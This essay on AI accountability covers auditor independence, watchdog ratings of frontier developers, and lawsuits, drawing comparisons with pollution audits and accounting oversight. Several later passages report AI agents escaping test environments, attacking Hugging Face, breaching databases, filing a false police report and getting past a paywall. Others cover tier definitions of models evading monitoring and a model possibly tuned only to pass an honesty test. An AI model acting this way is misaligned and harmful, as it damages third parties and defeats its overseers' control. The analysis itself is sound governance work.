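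The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks people are more enthusiastic about audits than the science yet justifies. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. They report results on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests.

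Her objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but weaker against one who certifies narrower facts, such as that the company repeated its tests on the version it released, or that its computing records rule out a large secret training run. These claims are less certain than a theorem, but two competent auditors with the same access should usually agree on them.

### Who pays the auditor

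Checking even a factual claim requires an auditor who is willing to contradict the company. In the best-known failure, Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from selling it other services, so losing the client would have been expensive.

AI evaluators can depend on a developer even if they take no fee. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model, and METR could do its work at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. Evaluators may also hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. The field is so small that these ties are hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI safety.

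Under proposed protections, lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on their former employer. Payment would not depend on the audit's result, and audit firms would avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but an AI auditor with only five or six possible clients could hardly keep every client below that.

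Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has named METR and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Yet in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell Claude-based services, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on this income, but a stricter rule would exclude business partners.

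### The factories of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has tested what happens when the company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Since 1996 many of its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' pollution three times a year and report to the state pollution board. The rules looked strict because the board could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row.

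Factories shopped for cheap and friendly auditors. Some could buy a report for $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers conducted with the board, involving 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system (233, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports such studies). The rest kept hiring their own auditors.

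The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

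Under the old system, 29% of audits reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit when the repeat measurement showed it was not. Many false readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

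The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped. But the old system already had certification and a limit on how long an auditor could keep a client, so those two protections were not enough.

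The Gujarat audits also had advantages that AI audits lack. Technicians could measure emissions from the same chimney twice and compare the result with a legal limit, and the board could close a plant. If nobody had acted on the honest reports, the factories would have had little reason to clean up.

### What the accounting inspectors find

American law deals with the same conflict in financial auditing by requiring inspections of auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to carry them out. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers have to pay for it.

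An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards and can fine a firm or bar it from this work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, question the staff and decide whether the evidence supported the firm's opinion.

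In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2023, the firm had signed without enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These figures do not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the average problem because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits. They are still high for a profession with detailed standards, long training and two decades of inspections, none of which AI auditing has.

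Inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared audit firms in foreign countries that admit PCAOB inspectors with firms in countries that don't. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

The inspectors need protection too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Some of its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating in staff exams. The PCAOB also depends on political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that part.

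The PCAOB's inspections resemble Gujarat's repeat measurements, but American companies still choose and pay their auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley gave that choice to a committee of independent directors instead of managers, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

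Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI to set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could test an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reach the same conclusion. To reduce the risk of capture, they would give many of the seats on its board to people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members.

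### A common fund for AI audits

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers also stop paying their assessors directly. Each leading company would instead pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that invests $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

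By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even the smallest of those contributions would cover several AAL-2 audits, or probably a year of continuous auditing at a higher level.

Koivula and Tlaie's plan would pay assessors centrally, as Gujarat did, and stop companies from choosing them. But it does not include unannounced repeat checks or extra pay for accuracy. Instead, it would set entry requirements for assessors and move them between companies after a fixed period. These measures are valuable, but they are similar to the protections that failed under Gujarat's old system.

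A better version would set aside part of the fund for a second team, which would repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on a stored copy of the same model. The first team would not know in advance which tests would be repeated. Assessors whose results repeatedly could not be reproduced would lose work. This would catch carelessness and results slanted in the developer's favor, but not flaws in the tests themselves, because both teams would make the same mistake.

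Purely random assignment would be harder than it was for factories, because a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace a specialist in computer security, and only a handful of organisations can do either job. The fund could match assessors to companies by skill and choose at random when more than one is suitable.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. This would be quick, but the fund would depend on the companies' goodwill, and a developer that disliked an assessor's report could stop paying or refuse access. Factories in Gujarat could not opt out in this way because the law required the audits, and the state could cut off the water and electricity of a plant that failed to submit one. A fund for AI would need a similar law.

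### The rules now

The current American arrangement leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will hire an external auditor, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of directors review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

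Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls under review, or by asking for an examination so narrow that it found nothing. Her firm would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but her criticism is correct. A developer could choose an AAL-2 audit or a check of its paperwork for ISO/IEC 42001, and either would count as hiring an auditor.

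Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Under a legal duty, a developer cannot dismiss its auditor and carry on without one, but the duty alone does not stop it from looking for a lenient one. There would be enough time before 2028 to set up a body that accredits auditors and inspects their work.

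The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised a consortium to build a profession of AI assurance, the work of measuring and reporting whether AI systems can be trusted. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs the consortium. Its first tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need, and work out what information clients should give them. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, probably starting with auditors.

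The UK government also considered accrediting whole firms and certifying their methods, but decided that the market was too immature. Certifying a method now might suggest that experts agree on it when they do not. The government had some reason for caution, because none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation that Britain's national accreditation service had approved.

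If auditing became a profession, individual auditors could lose their professional standing as well as a client, much as doctors can lose their licences. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. But the profession's first code will be voluntary, so an auditor who breaks it can keep working for any developer willing to hire her. The government or the developers' customers would have to insist on registered auditors to prevent this.

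## Does monitoring and rating by watchdog groups change what companies do?

A watchdog group can start work without the company's permission, which an auditor needs to see most of the evidence. Frontier developers now publish hundreds of pages about their safety practices, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it later reported. Getting anyone to act on the findings is harder, because the group cannot order them to.

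### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, keeps a public dashboard of changes to developers' safety policies and what it considers breaches of them. In September 2026, it accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It relied entirely on documents OpenAI had published.

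SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, so the group first had to determine which of OpenAI's two frameworks applied under the law. The older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under SB 53. The newer document covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

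OpenAI says it estimates these risks using three tiers. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but falls short of an expert, and it deceives people only under heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts and hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out its escape from human control.

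After May, OpenAI published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reported that none of them gave a tier in any of the four categories.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated the models under the older framework. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and the company rated Astra "critical", its top level, for cybersecurity.

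That reply is somewhat persuasive for weapons, because a careful reader can translate between the two frameworks. Tier 2 in the new framework means meaningful help for a novice making a known threat, which is almost exactly what "High" means in the old one.

Loss of control is harder to translate because, as The Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The framework does cover one part of the problem, a model's ability to improve AI systems, and OpenAI reported that no GPT-5.6 model reached "High" in that area. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. But two months after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, readers still cannot learn which tier OpenAI thinks Astra has reached for deception and evading oversight.

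OpenAI could make a better defence from its own wording. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", gives none for manipulation, and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". In the chapter on risk assessment, OpenAI describes how it reaches a judgment but does not promise to publish the tier. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention tiers. The Midas Project has therefore shown that OpenAI left out something the public would want to know. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, and only a court could settle that.

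### Arguing over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required OpenAI to add safeguards at that rating against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. It said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

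OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment.

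That is a weak basis for leaving out a safeguard. If OpenAI could not measure the model's independence properly, the cautious choice would have been to add the safeguards anyway. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could also have amended the wording before the release, as SB 53 allows.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, complains that no independent body could rule on the dispute. Gallagher also describes several other cases, and the group found it easiest to make its case where a company had committed to a specific number. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit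 did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made its model more honest, or it may have trained the model until it just passed.

The group had to rely on Google's own answers. In February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations for updates that materially improve performance. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible, but nobody outside Google could check it.

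Close reading of this kind gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's main safety policy, which stayed voluntary. OpenAI also has two frameworks, divided in a similar way, and says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires and has to develop with the science. Wanting that flexibility is reasonable, but companies may end up putting the promises most worth enforcing in the framework that is harder to enforce.

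### Has the state acted?

California has not publicly acted on any of these allegations. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny any investigation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, The Midas Project also argued in July that SpaceX's AI business may have broken SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. The state has taken no public enforcement action on that accusation either.

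The state has acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

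The accusation about internal policies resembles the Midas Project's arguments, but nothing on the record connects the suit to the group's work. The attack on Hugging Face would have drawn the state's attention whether or not anyone was reading system cards.

The complaint also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which no watchdog could have learned from a system card. The state says that even with a subpoena, it received mainly public material and redacted messages. A group without subpoena power sees only what a company chooses to publish, so it can notice a missing table much more easily than an undisclosed accident.

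### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Midas Project looks for particular broken promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, instead grades companies against each other twice a year. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers;
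- current harms, including scores on safety benchmarks, privacy and military use;
- the quality of the company's safety framework;
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, policies and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

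Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could give some indicators more weight than others. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
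|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The letter grades make some differences look bigger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, so its fall from a C+ may reflect a very small change in the experts' opinions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

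The choice of graders matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them have significant concerns about advanced AI, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded and leads Encode. People who worry about a danger often know the most about it, but a panel with a different outlook might well have graded companies less harshly on existential safety.

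Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer might decline to sign and still be careful with its models.

Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose model weights anyone can download, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about a bank that installs such controls, but it does not address users who download the model to remove its safety controls. Mistral also did not return the survey, where it could have explained its approach.

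### Do the grades measure safety or disclosure?

Two academic studies have scored developers in other ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic came first with only 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores may be natural for a young field, since airlines have had decades to develop their methods.

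*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

OpenAI can score 83% in one study and get a C from a panel because the assessments use different standards. Wang and colleagues compared companies with promises they had agreed to make. The framework study compared them with practices in industries that have caused deaths and learned from them. Neither approach is wrong, but a company can quote whichever result is more flattering.

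Wang and colleagues' results on one commitment show how a score based on disclosures can mislead. Companies had promised to protect their model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 received zero for this. Some of them may have had poor security, but the score can't distinguish them from any that had good security and didn't describe it because the details could help attackers.

The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it has difficulty separating poor transparency from poor practice, cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for information sharing, as one would expect if the companies that publish most also give graders the most to reward.

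The graders look beyond paperwork where they can. For example, the institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic, even though the company's whistleblowing policy read reasonably well. The benchmark scores come from testing the models, but benchmarks mostly cover how a model answers questions and would not show whether the computers used for testing were secure.

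In July 2026 the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its index, largely because OpenAI tested broadly and used outside testers. That same month OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which ranked first overall, disclosed escapes of its own. The grades may still have been right about which companies test most. But a company that runs dangerous tests more often also has more opportunities for an accident, and none of the index's 37 indicators directly measured whether a company's test environment could contain the model.

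Measuring disclosure is still useful. Outsiders could not have accused OpenAI of omitting its risk tiers if the company had never published any. But a B for openness isn't evidence that a model is under control, and a secretive company isn't necessarily reckless.

### What publicity has achieved elsewhere

In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies that received environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised ethical investors. Many of the companies got their first rating because KLD greatly expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, not because of anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the companies' toxic emissions using the same federal reports as the research on Responsible Care.

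Companies with poor ratings later improved more than the others. Nearly all of the difference came from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply. A bad rating seems to have worked when it drew attention to a problem that a regulator might pursue or that managers could fix cheaply.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) found that official publicity had a much larger effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection's fines passed a threshold, usually $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so Johnson could compare what happened around each of them afterwards.

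After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. He also found signs that employers feared their workers might demand better conditions or leave.

The AI industry is small enough that every developer would hear about a penalty against one of them. But the employers in Johnson's study were reading about a fine from an agency that could inspect them next. His result is therefore good evidence that a regulator should publicise its penalties, but weaker evidence that a non-profit can change companies' behaviour by publicising an accusation. If California ever fined a developer under SB 53, a blunt press release might influence developers more than the $1 million fine itself.

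An older example from AI itself involved no regulator. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament to test three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies and reported that all three products did worst on women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

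| | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first test had improved greatly, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered, lagged behind. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not show how fast those two were improving without the publicity. The named companies may also have tuned their software for this kind of photograph. Still, improvements of this size within months are unlikely to be due to chance.

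That audit had advantages that critics of frontier AI mostly lack. Anyone could buy access to the products and repeat the test. It produced one embarrassing number, and the companies could fix much of the problem by training on more varied photographs, which also improved their products. By contrast, a developer that paused work on its best model would lose sales to its competitors.

### Pledges that companies weakened anyway

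Poor grades did not stop the largest developers from weakening their safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic's change was the most striking, because its original Responsible Scaling Policy had been the strictest. The policy committed the company to pause if it did not have stated safeguards in place once a model reached certain abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, explained that it had put the company under "enormous" pressure to declare that its models lacked those abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in. Its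 chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Their argument has some merit, because if one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, a less careful one may release the same dangerous model. But the competition was already well known when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was only likely to matter once it became hard to keep.

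The grades may still have had an effect, since the companies might have weakened their pledges sooner or further without them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half the companies now reply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI, which had replied to every earlier survey, did not reply to this one.

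Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+ because it had published a fuller safety framework. It did so as American and European legal deadlines approached, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI published or updated their frameworks at about the same time. The deadlines are a simpler explanation for these changes than pressure from the ratings.

Chatterji and Toffel's results would predict roughly this pattern. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy or a longer framework with some staff time, and poor marks may encourage it to do so. Promising to stop training would hurt a company far more than a bad grade would, and no regulator backed the grade.

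An accident seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior more than its grades did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, because the existing disclosure rules had not covered the Hugging Face attack. It was also rewriting its own safety rules. Its motives were probably mixed, since the state was about to investigate it and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

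### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its commitment to pause.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

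Tegmark's institute had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier. He was not contradicting that ranking, because a company can rank first with only a C+. But most people hear about the ranking and not the standard behind it, so even a critical index can be good publicity for the top-ranked company.

Anthropic went public the day after the statement. According to the Associated Press, it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, making this the largest initial public offering on record at about $81 billion. The share price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

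The sale is weak evidence that reputation does not matter to investors. Large investors normally place their orders before trading begins, so most of them had probably decided before they could read the statement. The statement also contained little they did not know, because Anthropic had announced its new policy nine months earlier and had warned of a catastrophe caused by AI in its own share-offering document.

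Nobody can say what the shares would have sold for without the statement. They fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. With swings that large, even a loss of several billion dollars in value would be impossible to detect.

Investors may also have been the wrong audience. Someone investing for profit could read that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first and buy more shares. The people most likely to care are the researchers Anthropic wants to hire, its existing staff and the officials who might regulate it. Johnson's employers seem to have feared their own workers more than their customers. Anthropic needs people with rare skills, and many of them say they joined because of its reputation for safety. If the statement has an effect, it is more likely to appear in whom Anthropic can recruit and keep over the next year than in a share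 price over two weeks.

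## What can civil society achieve through courts and public officials?

A developer can ignore a bad grade or a critical open letter, but a judge can punish it for disobeying a court order. Civil society groups can seek such an order themselves if the law allows them to sue, or try to persuade a public official who already has that power.

### Why environmental groups can sue polluters

In an American federal court, a claimant has standing to sue only if the defendant has caused or threatens to cause them a concrete injury that the court could remedy. Someone who reads that a distant factory is violating its pollution permit normally has no standing to sue over it, even if they are right about the law.

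The Clean Water Act of 1972 made it much easier for members of the public to enforce US pollution law. A factory's permit sets numerical limits on what it may discharge, and the factory has to measure and report its discharges. Anyone can compare these reports with the permit. A group that finds breaches can sue 60 days after warning the company and the government, unless the government is already pursuing the company diligently in court. If the group wins, the judge can order the company to stop, make it pay the group's legal costs, and impose a fine, which goes to the US Treasury.

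The group still needs at least one member who has suffered harm, but the harm can be modest. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who lived near a South Carolina waste incinerator that discharged mercury into a river had stopped fishing and swimming there. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had damaged the river, but the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the residents' reasonable fear of the mercury was a sufficient injury.

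Laidlaw broke its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, and only 13 of those breaches came after the groups sued in 1992. The company might have fixed its equipment anyway, but it hadn't done so in the five years before the suit. It had also tried to block the suit by arranging for the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The federal judge ruled that this was not diligent enforcement, so the groups' suit could proceed.

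These suits can take more than a decade. In 2010 Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil over air pollution from its refinery and chemical works at Baytown, near Houston, relying on the company's own records. A federal appeals court upheld a $14.25 million penalty in December 2024.

A system card is a bit like a factory's discharge report, since the company writes it and anyone can read it. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its safety framework, much as the Clean Water Act requires a factory to follow its permit. But the developer writes its own framework, and SB 53, unlike the Clean Water Act, doesn't let the public sue when the developer violates the framework.

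California could change that. Its Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires companies to warn people about toxic chemicals. If officials do not sue a company for breaking the law, anyone else may do so after giving 60 days' notice, and keep a quarter of the penalty. Some manufacturers have removed chemicals from their products to avoid such suits, but the law has also supported a small group of law firms that file large numbers of claims and settle them for fees. This would be less of a problem in AI because there are so few large frontier developers to sue, and leaving out the reward would remove most of the incentive to file such claims.

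### How much a fine would hurt

For now, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a group such as the Midas Project can send him its evidence but cannot sue for them itself. Even if he wins, the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. A single maximum penalty of $1 million would be 0.00025% of that, or roughly 80 seconds of revenue.

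The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $12 billion for the same company. To reach that figure under SB 53, California would have to prove 12,000 violations that each deserved the maximum penalty, and it might have trouble finding a dozen. The Midas Project complained that three OpenAI system cards each omitted the risk tier for four categories. If a court treated each omission as a separate violation, OpenAI would owe at most $12 million.

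The European figure is also a maximum, and the Commission would presumably fine a company far less for a late report than for hiding a dangerous model. Still, a European fine could be large enough to affect a developer's decisions, whereas an American one would matter mostly because of the publicity and what the company had to disclose during the case.

### Asking a judge to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking much more than a fine. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

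They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. Private claimants cannot get damages or penalties under it, but a court can order a company to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems;
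- developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

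The second order might affect the companies sooner, because they already use AI heavily in their research. But the order would be easy to evade if a company could comply by having a person approve each day's experiments without really supervising them.

The groups' best evidence is incidents in which AI agents acted without anyone telling them to. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies says that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments in July and that the company did not discover this for days. It also cites news reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, and that Anthropic's agents sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

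The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders at length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

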